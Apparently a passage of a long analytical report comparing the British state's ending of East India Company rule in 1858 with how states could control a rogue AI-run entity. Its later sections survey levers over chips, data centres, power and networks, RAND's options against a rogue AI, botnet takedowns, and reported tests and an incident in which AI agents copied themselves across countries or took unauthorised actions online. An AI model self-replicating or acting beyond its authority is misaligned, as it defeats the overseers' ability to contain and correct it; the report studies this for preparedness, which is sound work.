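At Lucknow, the capital of Oudh, which the Company had annexed the year before, about 1,700 defenders held out in the British Residency from the end of June. The core of the garrison was a single Crown regiment, but roughly two fifths of the defenders were Indian. A relief force fought its way in on 25 September and was then besieged as well. In November Sir Colin Campbell, the new commander-in-chief, reached the Residency with about 5,000 men and brought the garrison out. He had too few troops to hold the city.

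The navy played its most direct part in the fighting here. HMS *Shannon*, a steam frigate sent out for the war in China, had reached Calcutta in August. Her captain, William Peel, formed several hundred sailors and marines into a naval brigade and took them up the Ganges with the ship's heavy guns. In November they dragged some of these guns close to the walls of the Shah Najaf, a fortified tomb that blocked Campbell's way to the Residency. A second ship, HMS *Pearl*, landed a smaller brigade. The sailors were good gunners and Campbell badly needed siege artillery, but there were too few of them to decide a war fought over much of northern India.

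By March 1858 Campbell had about 20,000 men, including many of the troops shipped from Britain, and he took Lucknow with the help of several thousand soldiers from Nepal. Sea transport mattered far more at Lucknow than at Delhi. With only the forces available in the summer of 1857, the British might have held the Punjab and Bengal, but they would have struggled to reconquer Oudh, where much of the countryside had joined the revolt.

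In central India Sir Hugh Rose led another campaign with Crown regiments, troops of the Bombay army and men from Hyderabad, a large allied state. He captured Jhansi in April and Gwalior in June. The Bombay army had its own mutinies, the worst of them at Kolhapur, but most of its men stayed in service, and the Madras army stayed almost entirely quiet. If all three presidency armies had risen together, the British would have had to fight for their ports before they could land troops. The separation of the armies had hindered commanders who wanted to combine them, but it was now very valuable to the British.

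The princes also helped in less obvious ways. Scindia, the ruler of Gwalior, had a force under British officers that mutinied in June 1857 and pressed him to lead it against the British. According to the British agent at his court, whom David quotes, Scindia delayed and made promises for four months, and let the mutineers march only when the British had enough troops to retake Delhi. David also cites a letter attributed to Scindia that congratulates a rebel ruler on driving out the English. If the letter is genuine, Scindia was staying on good terms with both sides, as a sensible ruler might when he could not tell who would win.

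Crown troops supplied the manpower for the reconquest of 1858. But in 1857, when the British came closest to losing northern India, the outcome depended just as much on Punjabi and Gurkha soldiers, the Company's European troops, and the armies and princes who did not join the revolt. They gave the ships carrying Crown reinforcements time to arrive, so Crown regiments and ships do not fully explain the outcome.

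But the war changed the military balance between Crown and Company. The number of Crown regiments in India rose from 27 to 76. By 1859, David reports, there were 77,000 Crown officers and men and 21,000 Company Europeans there, so the Crown's share of the European troops had risen in two years from a little over half to nearly four fifths. The Bengal army, which might once have ruled out a forced takeover, had largely destroyed itself in the rebellion.

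### How the Act transferred the forces

The Government of India Act received royal assent on 2 August 1858. Section 56 turned the Company's military and naval forces into the Queen's Indian forces. The soldiers owed her the same service they had owed the Company, but only within the same territories and for the same length of time. They kept their pay, pensions, allowances and rules of promotion, and India continued to pay for them. Section 57 allowed the Crown to set different terms for men who joined later.

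The clause avoided most of the trouble that had defeated Dundas's merger in the 1790s. Officers kept their seniority and no regiment had to join the British Army. For the time being the Queen had two armies in India, the regular one and the one she had taken over from the Company. But the Act did not require the soldiers' consent to the change.

### The White Mutiny

The Company's European soldiers had enlisted with the Company, and in 1859 many of them argued that Parliament could not transfer them to the Crown without their consent. They wanted the government either to discharge them or to re-enlist them and pay each man a new recruit's bounty. The government answered that the end of Company rule had not changed their conditions of service.

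*European Mutiny in India*, an anonymous magazine article of 1859, argues the men's case. The writer says he had served as a private in the Company's horse artillery twenty-five years earlier and had since become a merchant and a member of Parliament. He objects that the government had transferred the men as a landowner sells livestock with an estate. He writes that he had agreed to fight Britain's enemies in the East and would never have agreed to serve in other colonies or at home. Company service also offered an educated private the chance of a comfortable post in a civil or supply department, with a bungalow, a pony and enough money to marry.

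His fear of service elsewhere was a weak argument against the Act itself, because section 56 kept the old territorial limits, but it was quite a good prediction of what the government would do next. His case on consent was stronger, because a soldier who had signed up with one employer could reasonably think that a different one should at least ask for his consent.

Sir Charles Wood, by then secretary of state for India, told the Commons on 5 July 1859 that the claim was "totally unfounded", according to Hansard. He said the men had forgotten the oath they took on enlisting, and that one of them, when shown it, had admitted he had no reason to complain. Wood's argument works only if the oath had already bound them to the Crown as well as to the Company. The former gunner's account tends to support Wood's point about forgetting, since he writes that he did not know what he had sworn and had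 regarded the oath as a formality. Wood may have been right about the law, but many of the soldiers had never taken the oath seriously.

By then the protest had spread to several stations in Bengal. Men of the 1st Bengal European Light Cavalry refused to turn out for parade and would do only guard and barrack duties. Elsewhere soldiers held meetings and ignored orders. This was mutiny under military law, but the men demanded a bounty or a discharge and did not try to seize power or restore the Company. Their protest looks more like a strike than a rebellion. Stanley's *White mutiny*, a history of the Bengal Europeans, links it to the force's own customs and to ideas about rights and work that the men had brought from Britain.

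In the summer of 1859 the government in India had more than enough Crown troops to put down the protest, yet it gave way. It refused the bounty but offered a discharge and a free passage home to any man who wanted them. Shipping thousands of trained men home was expensive, but much safer than a fight. The rebellion was barely over, and ordering British soldiers to fire on other British soldiers in front of the Indian regiments would have been dangerous. It was also far from certain that the Crown troops would obey.

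Many more men accepted than the government can have wanted. Roberts writes that 10,000 of the 16,000 men in the local European force went home. Another count gives 10,116 officers and soldiers, of whom 2,809 later re-enlisted in the British Army. Sources differ more on the size of the whole force. David puts it at 21,000 in 1859, which would mean that about half left instead of nearly two thirds. Either way, the government lost a large part of a veteran European force and had to send out recruits to replace the men who left.

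The men won their discharge, and their protest helped to end the separate force they had served in. In March 1859, shortly before the protest, a majority of a royal commission on the Indian army had recommended abolishing the local European regiments, arguing that they caused professional jealousy and were less disciplined than the regulars. The protest made the criticism of their discipline hard to answer. In 1860 Parliament ended enlistment for service in India alone and approved merging the local European regiments with the British Army.

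Roberts describes a serious argument over the merger. Opponents feared that India would pay more for its troops and have less control over them, and that Britain would withdraw them whenever a crisis arose in Europe. Supporters thought it absurd for the Queen to keep a second European army outside the control of the Horse Guards. Roberts thought the merger unavoidable and good for both services, but he conceded that the opponents' fears had partly come true.

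In the reorganisation that followed, nine of the Company's European infantry regiments became the 101st to 109th Regiments of Foot. Three of its new European cavalry regiments became the 19th, 20th and 21st Hussars. Its European gunners joined the Royal Artillery and its engineers the Royal Engineers. The Indian regiments stayed outside the British Army, and the three presidency armies remained separate until 1895. Their British officers now came from the new Staff Corps, which promoted them after fixed periods of service.

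Welsch argues in *Breaking the Officers' Sword* (2022) that the Company's rule ended because its white officers had failed to preserve their independence. The rebellion had destroyed their old argument about the sepoys' loyalty, and the protest of 1859 did not restore their influence. This convincingly explains why a merger that failed in the 1790s now succeeded. It fits the ordinary soldiers less well, since they asked for money or a passage home and got the passage.

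### Keeping the advantage

The Peel Commission, named after its chairman, the war secretary Jonathan Peel, heard 47 witnesses and reported in March 1859. It mostly asked how many European troops India needed and how to organise them alongside the Indian regiments. David notes that it was mainly interested in deterring another rebellion and had not been set up to find the causes of this one.

It recommended a permanent European force of about 80,000, with 50,000 in Bengal and 15,000 each in Madras and Bombay. It also recommended that the cavalry and infantry have no more than two Indian soldiers to each European in Bengal, and no more than three in Madras and Bombay. Before the rebellion, India as a whole had more than five sepoys to each European. The new ratio stayed at about two to one until 1914.

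The commission also wanted the artillery to be mainly European. The government went further and abolished all the regular Indian artillery. It kept Indian gunners only in irregular units, which were five mountain batteries in the Punjab and four batteries at Hyderabad. Indian infantry could still mutiny after this, but they would have hardly any artillery to use against the nearest European troops, who would have plenty.

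To avoid a repeat of what happened at Delhi, the army grouped one European regiment with every two Indian ones, so that no major station was without European troops. It also changed whom it recruited. The old Bengal infantry had come largely from high-caste Hindus of one region, and the mutiny had spread quickly among them. The commission proposed mixing men of different castes and nationalities within each regiment, but Wood preferred to make the regiments different from each other. He wrote in 1861 that if one regiment mutinied, he wanted the next to be "so alien that it would be ready to fire into it".

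For two decades the Bengal army tried both methods. Officers of the fully mixed regiments then reported that long service together was eroding the differences between their men and making them loyal to the regiment as a whole. The government in India thought this change, which most armies would have welcomed, increased the danger of mutiny, and it ended the mixed system in 1883. By then the army was drawing most of its men from the Punjab, Nepal and the north-west frontier.

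The Indian army had no mutinies between the end of the rebellion and 1886. It had seven between then and 1914, mostly peaceful protests about pay and conditions. David attributes this partly to the new ratio and the control of artillery. He gives at least as much weight to better treatment, including higher pay for cavalrymen and Indian officers, promotion by merit, more responsibility for Indian officers, and uniforms that suited the climate. Ordinary infantrymen got no rise in basic pay until 1895, and by the late 1870s most regiments were short of men.

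## Why the Company gave way without a fight

The Company's surrender in 1858 has three plausible explanations. The state's superior force may have made resistance hopeless. The Company may have been so thoroughly a product of law that its directors, shareholders and officers never thought of armed resistance. Or the rebellion may have destroyed so much of its army that it had little left to resist with. It matters which is right, because an organisation with no habit of obeying the law might behave very differently in the same position.

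### Mill's petition

The Company resisted only with arguments. When ministers told the directors that they intended to end Company rule, the philosopher John Stuart Mill, a senior official in the Company's London office, drafted a petition to both Houses of Parliament. According to Hansard, a large majority of the directors approved it, and the shareholders adopted it after several days' debate, with very few dissenting. Thomas Baring presented it to the Commons on 9 February 1858.

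Mill began his text, which the Online Library of Liberty reproduces, by claiming that the Company had won India for Britain at its own expense while governments answerable to Parliament were losing America. Parliament had renewed the Company's powers less than five years before, and ministers had not accused it of any failure. Since the 1780s, a minister had had the final say over the Company's instructions to India. Mill argued that if British rule had failed, ministers were at least as much to blame, and it made no sense to abolish only the Company's half of the system. This was a good debating point, but in making it Mill conceded that the Company had been under a minister's control for over seventy years.

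Mill also listed what the Company had already given up at Parliament's wish. It had lost part of its trade in 1813 and the rest in 1833, when it also handed over commercial assets of nearly £16 million to the government of India. In 1853 it had accepted a smaller board of directors. He wrote that it would now give up its trust "without a murmur" if anyone could devise a better system. He thought a better system would need a council that could check the minister, with about as many members as the existing board of eighteen, most of them not appointed by the minister. The petition ended by asking only for an inquiry, and for no change until the fighting in India was over.

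Mill gave the army one short paragraph, asking that its officers keep their Queen's commissions and their equal rank with officers of the regular army. Elsewhere he mentioned the "overwhelming British force" then arriving in India, but he was concerned with how Indians would see it, not with any danger to the Company. He warned that if the Company was abolished just as these troops landed, Indians might conclude that Britain meant to attack their religions, which could lead to a general rising. This warning was the closest he came to a threat, and it resembled the Madras officers' claim after 1809 that only they could keep the sepoys loyal.

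Mill's silence about a revolt is weak evidence by itself, since nobody would announce one in a petition to Parliament. The Company's later conduct is better evidence. On 15 July, with a bill close to passing, the Company petitioned the Lords to let its lawyers speak against the bill. According to Hansard, the Earl of Shaftesbury presented this petition out of respect for the Company, although he disagreed with it.

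The Company did get better terms. In February the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, had proposed a council of eight members, all appointed by the Crown. His government fell soon afterwards over another matter, and the Act that passed in August created a council of fifteen, seven of them chosen by the directors. Mill's arguments may have helped, though the change of government probably mattered more.

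### Testing the explanations

By early 1858 an armed revolt by the Company would have been hopeless. Crown regiments were landing every month. By November the Queen's troops numbered nearly 100,000, including those still at sea or under orders to sail, according to George Dodd's history of the rebellion (Litres edition).

But the Company had also obeyed in 1833, when it probably had more soldiers than the whole British regular army. That year it gave up the last of its trade, the purpose for which it had been founded. The force that mattered may have been in London, where the government could have closed the Company's headquarters with a few constables. If so, the number of Crown regiments in India does not explain why the directors obeyed.

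The legal explanation does better here. The Company existed because of a charter and a series of Acts, and its leaders knew that Parliament could end it. In an 1813 petition recorded in Hansard, they recounted that an Act under William III had continued the old London company's corporate status only until the state paid off a loan. *India questions in 1853* (Tamil Digital Library) calls Company rule a "lease" that Parliament renewed from time to time. Most shareholders also had no connection with the army. When Mill gave evidence to a parliamentary committee a few years before the rebellion, a questioner cited a return showing that only 253 of the 1,760 people who voted for directors had ever served the government in India. The rest had a dividend to protect, and a war against the Crown would have endangered it.

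Some Company officers did consider using force, in 1766 and 1809, but against the Company's own governors, and they wanted better treatment under British rule. Habit also depends partly on force, because people tend to acquire the habit of obeying laws in countries where the state can enforce them.

The collapse of the Bengal army is the weakest explanation of why the Company obeyed. The Madras army and most of the Bombay army were intact, about 20,000 Company Europeans were still in service, and the Company had raised new regiments in the Punjab. The directors would still have had a large force if they had wanted to fight and the men had been willing. They had also accepted the Board of Control in 1784, when they had all three armies.

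The collapse does help explain the timing. Parliament had left the Company in place in 1853. According to Hansard, Palmerston told the Commons that emergencies expose the faults of a system, as the Crimean War had exposed faults in the army's administration.

Law and habit therefore best explain why the Company obeyed. The state's superior force would very probably have decided a fight, but nobody on the Company's side seems to have needed to consider it.

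### The price of a peaceful surrender

Force can shape a settlement even when nobody uses it. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell have used a simple bargaining model to explain why states sometimes fight wars when a deal would leave both sides better off. The same model can describe a dispute between a state and an organisation.

Suppose the organisation holds an asset worth V, such as the right to govern a province. If it fights, it has a probability p of keeping the asset, and the fight costs it c whether it wins or loses. On average, fighting is worth pV − c. It will therefore give way if the state offers it at least that much. The table shows three cases in which the asset is worth 100.

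| Chance of keeping the asset (p) | Cost of fighting (c) | Value of fighting (pV − c) | Least the state must offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | −10 | Nothing |
| 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 75 | 75 |

An organisation with an 80% chance of winning and little to lose may never have to fight, because the state will let it keep three quarters of what it has. Peace alone therefore doesn't show that the state is stronger, and the terms of the peace are better evidence of each side's strength.

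In the model, a state may also have reason to attack early. Suppose the organisation now has p = 0.5 and, if left alone, will reach the position in the last row of the table. The state loses 20 by fighting. If it fights now, it has an even chance of taking an asset worth 100, so it can expect 50 − 20 = 30. If it waits and settles later, it must leave the organisation 75 and can keep at most 25, so it does slightly better by fighting now.

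Both sides would do even better if they settled now, with the organisation taking 40, for instance, and promising never to ask for more. But the organisation would have good reason to break this promise once it was stronger, and the state can foresee this. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A settlement can avoid it by removing the organisation's means of growing stronger, as the Act of 1858 did when it took the Company's armies along with its territories.

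For the Company in 1858, p was close to zero and c was very large, since officers who fought the Queen could have hanged for treason. By the model, the Company should have given way even if the state offered it nothing. Yet its shareholders kept their dividend, its directors chose nearly half of the new council, and its officers kept their pay and seniority. These terms are consistent with the model, which gives only the least that a state must offer. Ministers were able to offer more, and they needed many of the same people to go on governing India.

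The model's most serious limit is that it leaves out law and habit. It assumes that an organisation works out its chances before deciding whether to obey, but nothing in Mill's petition suggests that the directors did. It predicts the same surrender from a company that would rebel if it expected to win and from one that obeys the law without considering its chances. Habit can still affect the prediction through p, which is very low for any organisation whose officers won't fire on the state's troops, however many soldiers it has.

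The model also treats the organisation as one person, whereas the Company's directors, shareholders, officers and sepoys all wanted different things. And it assumes that both sides know p. In reality either side may misjudge its chances, and an organisation may bluff about its strength, which is another way they can end up in a war both would have preferred to avoid.

### What others make of the Company's army

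Swati Srivastava's *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* is the most detailed study of how the Company saw its own authority. She used the records of 16,740 meetings of its managers and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. Over that time, she finds, the Company stopped treating its authority as lent by the Crown and Parliament and began to claim it as its own right. In a summary for ProMarket, she connects the change to war, because each peace negotiation forced the Company to defend its claim to rule. She writes that its forces were larger than England's by 1800, though that date is probably a few decades too early. In her account, military force made the Company think of itself as a sovereign, and the state responded with Acts of Parliament in 1773 and 1784.

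Srivastava's findings count against any claim that the Company had always submitted to legal authority. Robert Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the Company were "sovereigns of a rich, populous, fruitful country", whereas Mill wrote in 1858 that it had acquired its empire "for this country". Srivastava's records end in 1795, so they can't show when the tone changed, but decades of supervision by ministers probably contributed a lot to the change. If so, the state had helped create the habit of obedience from which it benefited in 1858.

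Srivastava also quotes *Outsourcing Empire*, a history of company-states by Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman. They argue that by the mid-1800s the international system had become much less tolerant of companies that governed, and that people presumed the powers of government, including keeping an army and making war, belonged to states alone. On this view, a private army became illegitimate without having to be defeated. This fits the Company's quiet end well, though a general change in ideas cannot explain why Parliament acted in 1858 and not in 1853.

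Other writers use the Company as a warning about technology firms. The political scientist Allison Stanger did so in a September 2025 essay, which survives in a long extract in The Jackpot's *The AI Raj*. She argues that AI firms are taking over public functions by the same process as the Company did, but with data centres and algorithms instead of the private army that enforced the Company's tax collection. Stanger (2026) repeats the comparison in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, recalling that the Company taxed, raised armies and judged millions of people "before the Crown stepped in".

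Stanger explains persuasively how a company can gradually acquire public powers, but she says little about why the Crown was able to step in. A state's ability to do so depends a great deal on whether the entity relies on soldiers or data centres. A data centre can't use force against the police, but a government may find it harder to replace than a regiment.

William Dalrymple, who wrote *The Anarchy*, is more optimistic about what states can do. In an August 2026 essay for the New York Times, reprinted by DT Next, he repeats the doubtful claim that the Company's army was twice the size of Britain's by 1803. He notes that today's technology firms have no standing armies but increasingly have other military capabilities. His main example is Elon Musk's refusal in 2022 to provide Starlink satellite coverage near Crimea, which reportedly frustrated a Ukrainian naval drone operation. He concludes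 that "States can master corporations" through legislation, and that governments now lack only the nerve to legislate.

An Act of Parliament ended Company rule, as Dalrymple says, but an Act works only if people obey it or the state can make them, and he largely takes this for granted. His own account also suggests that Parliament lacked more than nerve. Parliament took 85 years to bring the Company under control, partly because many of its members owned Company shares and public credit depended on the Company.

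Another difference is that technology magnates may not need armies. Atal, Taggart and colleagues (2025) note in *Oligarchic sovereignty* that colonial companies kept their own troops, while today's magnates use the state to turn their property into territory. Their examples include investors in Greenland's minerals who encouraged the American government to acquire the island. Such a firm is militarily weak, but that is of little help to the state if the firm can influence the government that would have to coerce it.

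All these comparisons concern firms run by people. To apply the history to an AI-run entity, one has to work out how much of the British state's advantage depended on its opponents being British gentlemen.

### Five conditions

The state's advantage over the Company rested on five conditions. This list is this report's own interpretation of the history, not one taken from the writers above. All five conditions held in 1858, so the Company's case cannot show which were necessary.

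1. The Company's supply was within the state's reach. It needed the Crown's permission to recruit in Britain, and its soldiers and weapons travelled by sea routes that the Royal Navy protected. This condition held only in part, since the sepoys and the taxes that paid them came from India.

2. Its owners and offices were within the state's reach. The directors met in the City of London, most of the shareholders' influence was there, and Parliament could change or end the Company's legal powers. No victory in India would have protected any of this.

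3. The state had a force outside the Company. Crown regiments served in India under the state's own officers, and by 1859 they greatly outnumbered the Company's former European troops. Without them, ministers would have had to rely on the Company's army to discipline the Company.

4. The Company's servants owed the state allegiance. Its officers held the Queen's commissions and mostly hoped to retire to Britain. Keigwin at Bombay in 1683 and the men of the White Mutiny defied their superiors without trying to break with the Crown. Many sepoys did reject British rule in 1857, but they fought the Company as well as the Crown.

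5. The state could bear the cost of coercion. This had not always been so. When the Company ran out of money in 1772, Parliament lent it £1.4 million because, as Dalrymple writes, it could not afford to let it fail. By 1858 the Company no longer traded, and its officials and soldiers could carry on under the Crown. Palmerston said that the only difference in India would be who signed the next despatch from London.

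In the bargaining model, the state's control of supply, its separate force and the officers' allegiance all lowered the Company's chance of winning a fight. The Company also had more to lose by fighting because its owners and offices were in London. The state had little to lose by 1858 because it could replace the directors without replacing the people who ran India.

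## Reaching the machines an AI-run entity needs

Without recruits from Britain, the Company's European regiments would have wasted away over a few years, whereas software stops as soon as its computer loses power. An AI-run entity needs chips, buildings to house and cool them, electricity, network links and people to make repairs. For now it has to get all of these from suppliers who must obey some government. A state's power over these supplies depends on which government the suppliers must obey and on whether anyone can find the machines.

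### Chips and data centres

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). TSMC needs machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. The United States uses export licences to decide where many of the finished chips may go. In January 2026 it began to consider case by case whether to license sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the new rule could permit exports of up to a million chips.

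Licensing is a slow form of coercion, because chips already in a data centre keep working for years. Smugglers also get around it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An AI-run entity with money and a few front companies could presumably buy some chips the same way.

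Large data centres are much harder to conceal than chips. The biggest in November 2026 was New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic. It could draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. Colossus 2 in Tennessee came next with 946, then OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, with 824. Microsoft is building one in Wisconsin that should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch estimates the data centres' capacity from satellite pictures, building permits and the cooling equipment visible on site, and about one in five of its estimates is probably wrong by a factor of more than 1.4. A government with inspectors and search warrants could make much more accurate estimates.

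Epoch AI finds that 72% of this computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022, and about 10% in China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

Even a leading AI developer may use a data centre that another company owns. Epoch AI, for example, lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. A court could order the owner of such a site to lock out an AI-run entity, and the police could go in if the owner refused. A small entity that rented servers from a cloud company would be even easier to stop, since the company could close its account within minutes.

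This gives the US government a strong position and most other governments a weak one. If an AI-run entity caused harm in Britain while running on servers in Virginia, British ministers would have to ask the US government to act, whereas in 1858 Britain didn't need anyone's permission to stop recruits from leaving its ports.

### Power, links and repairs

Electricity is the quickest thing to cut. A grid operator can open a switch at a substation, and a data centre's backup generators usually have fuel for only a day or two. A 2025 Texas law requires large new users (75 megawatts or more) to let grid operators disconnect them in a severe shortage. In August 2026 Texas also paused grid approvals for data centres.

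A state that can withhold approval can stop a big site from opening, but pausing approvals does not turn off a site that is already running. Texas controls only its own grid, so a company can build elsewhere or generate its own power, as Musk's firm did in Memphis when it installed gas turbines for the first Colossus. The pipeline that supplies the gas can also be shut. The 2025 law covers only shortages, so officials would need a court's backing or emergency powers to switch off a company for defying an order.

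Governments have legal powers to shut down networks. Under the Communications Act of 1934, an American president who has proclaimed a state or threat of war can close wire communications facilities, though no president has used this power against the internet. In Britain, the Communications Act 2003 lets a minister have the regulator suspend a network or service to protect national security or public safety. To cut off a building, a telecoms company only has to turn off the ports or pull out the fibres. This leaves the machines intact for investigators, but the software keeps running inside.

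Withholding repairs is the slowest of these ways to apply pressure. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly four fifths of them from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software restarted the job automatically almost every time, but people still had to replace the broken parts. If the technicians at a large site walked out, or the police kept them away, the site would probably lose capacity gradually over weeks and months. Technicians could also switch the machines off, so they would be a risk to an AI-run entity even while they were at work.

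A government that wants to stop an AI-run entity does not need an army to reach the entity's machines if they are in a few buildings in its own country. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) notes that Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centres, so officials would still have to act in several places at once.

### Software spread over many countries

An AI-run entity would be hard to reach if its software had copied itself onto machines in dozens of countries, some of which wouldn't cooperate. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, looked for ways to deal with this problem in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He considered only measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, against an AI that threatened the survival of the government or of humanity.

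His most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires. At the peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy small components. Inside a windowless building with metal siding, the field would be a tenth as strong, and the antenna would pick up about 50 volts. Many data centres are built like that, so the pulse might wreck much other equipment but leave the data centres, its main target, intact. It could still disrupt the AI by bringing down the power grid.

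The attack would also take many weapons. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. The explosions would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might fire back. People would also lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight whatever was left of the AI. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold.

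A worldwide internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. One method uses the Border Gateway Protocol, which lets networks tell each other how to reach the addresses they serve. If the handful of companies that run the internet's backbone withdrew their routes together, almost all of the internet would become unreachable. The United States would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably foreign. Monitoring systems might also detect the change and reverse it automatically, and a capable AI might find routes through smaller networks.

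The main obstacle to using the domain name system against an AI-run entity is that software can work without it. The system turns names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. The names exist for people's convenience, and software can use the numbers directly. The system still looks like an easier target because twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. The others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. But the root servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and other computers store the answers, so most lookups would go on working for about a day.

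Vermeer also considers physically disconnecting the internet. Undersea cables carry over 99% of internet traffic between continents, and a few exchange points, where networks meet, handle a disproportionate share of the rest. By one estimate, 50 to 70% of all traffic in 2016 passed through data centres in a single Virginia county. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are over 1,000 exchanges and 600 cables, existing or planned, large companies also have private links, and satellites would still work. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to work without the internet to remove it from every machine.

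The last option is to use other AI tools against the rogue system. What Vermeer calls "digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for the rogue system and delete it. Both would have to break into computers and adapt as fast as the rogue system, and tools with that much freedom might themselves escape control. Restrictions strong enough to prevent this could make them too weak to defeat it. Vermeer still thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, partly because a government could give a hunter/killer whole data centres to run on, while the rogue system would have to use whatever computers it could find.

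His pessimism is reasonable for the case he chose, but that case is extreme. He assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers, and Meta's repairs suggest that no current system could do so for long. He also leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he says would probably be better where officials knew the targets. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* that even a superintelligent system would still be limited by computation and physics. Every copy has to run on a machine, and every machine is in some country's territory or at least under some company's control.

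Vermeer concludes that governments should agree on local and national responses before a crisis, because there would be no time to negotiate them during one. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) similarly recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures.

### The police and botnets

Police forces already have experience with unwanted software on computers in many countries, from their operations against botnets. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely, usually to steal bank details, send spam or install other malicious programs. Three of the largest operations against botnets had similar results.

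| Botnet | Police action | Computers infected | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gameover Zeus | June 2014 | 500,000 to 1 million | A new version appeared within weeks |
| Emotet | January 2021 | Over 1.6 million | It returned in November 2021 |
| Qakbot | August 2023 | Over 700,000 | New attacks began in December 2023 |

The numbers of computers freed are less certain than the numbers infected, because some machines were switched off or unreachable. The operations worked at first. Emotet's hijacked computers received commands from central servers, which police in eight countries took over and later used to send out a file that removed Emotet. The FBI did much the same with Qakbot. Gameover Zeus was harder because its computers passed commands to one another. Investigators had to send them false information until they connected to servers the authorities controlled.

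American law has partly adapted to such cases. Since 2016 a single judge has been able to authorise remote searches of hijacked computers across the country. Before then, the police might have needed warrants in many districts. But an American warrant still has no force in France, and all three operations depended on foreign police.

The botnets came back mainly because the people behind them were still free. The United States has never managed to arrest the alleged leader of Gameover Zeus, who is Russian. A rogue AI could be hard to eradicate for a similar reason, since it might have copies in countries like Russia instead of accomplices there. It would also not need central servers, because each copy could make its own decisions, whereas a hijacked computer that loses contact with its controllers mostly does nothing until it receives new commands.

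On the other hand, a capable AI model is too large to run unnoticed on an old office computer, as a botnet's program can. A state may also be able to make an organisation obey without eradicating it. An AI-run entity that lost most of its machines every few months would have trouble keeping customers, and it might accept the state's terms to avoid this. The state would have little such leverage over software that did not need customers and only had to keep running long enough to do one disastrous thing.

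### Can AI systems copy themselves?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for skills they would need to copy themselves without permission, such as obtaining computing power and keeping access to it. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded over 60% of the time. They were better at the early stages, getting money and computers, than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there.

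The UK AI Security Institute judged that these models were unlikely to replicate in the real world, where they would have to complete all the steps in order and unnoticed. The tests were simplified, and several used imitations of payment firms and cloud providers. The institute explains elsewhere that a model that fails the separate tasks probably can't replicate, but passing them all would not prove that it can. The institute had also seen no model try to replicate unprompted.

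Those results are over a year old. In May 2026 Palisade Research reported that agents could break into another computer and start a working copy of a model there. The best models' success rate had risen from 6% to 81% in a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. In one run, an agent moved through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, leaving a copy in each. Crossing a border was no harder for it than moving between neighbouring machines. A police force in any one of those countries would have needed help from the other three governments to reach every copy.

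The researchers had told the agents to do this, chosen the target computers and left weaknesses in them. Claude and GPT models cannot reach their own weights, the large files of numbers that make up a model, so they installed copies of Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Palisade's simulation, which reached 13,000 copies in twelve hours, assumed an unlimited supply of suitable targets, and the researchers call the figure an upper limit. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test computers to "soft jelly". He said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new copy would be very noticeable.

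O'Reilly is probably right about well-run companies, but many organisations barely monitor their networks. The Palisade result is good evidence that the technical steps are possible, but weak evidence about how far an agent would get before someone stopped it.

An incident in July 2026 shows how much easier it is to stop agents on machines one controls. The UK AI Security Institute ran a test 122 times, and in ten of those runs agents took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, security staff noticed unusual data leaving the research systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering what was going on. It helped greatly that the institute owned the systems. If the agents had already installed copies abroad, the staff would have needed an operation like the one that brought down Emotet.

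A model could also conceivably reproduce without moving its own weights, by writing the code and training material for a new model. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) investigates this approach, but its experiments on this use models with at most about 1.2 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while leading models have hundreds of billions or more.

### Size and concealment

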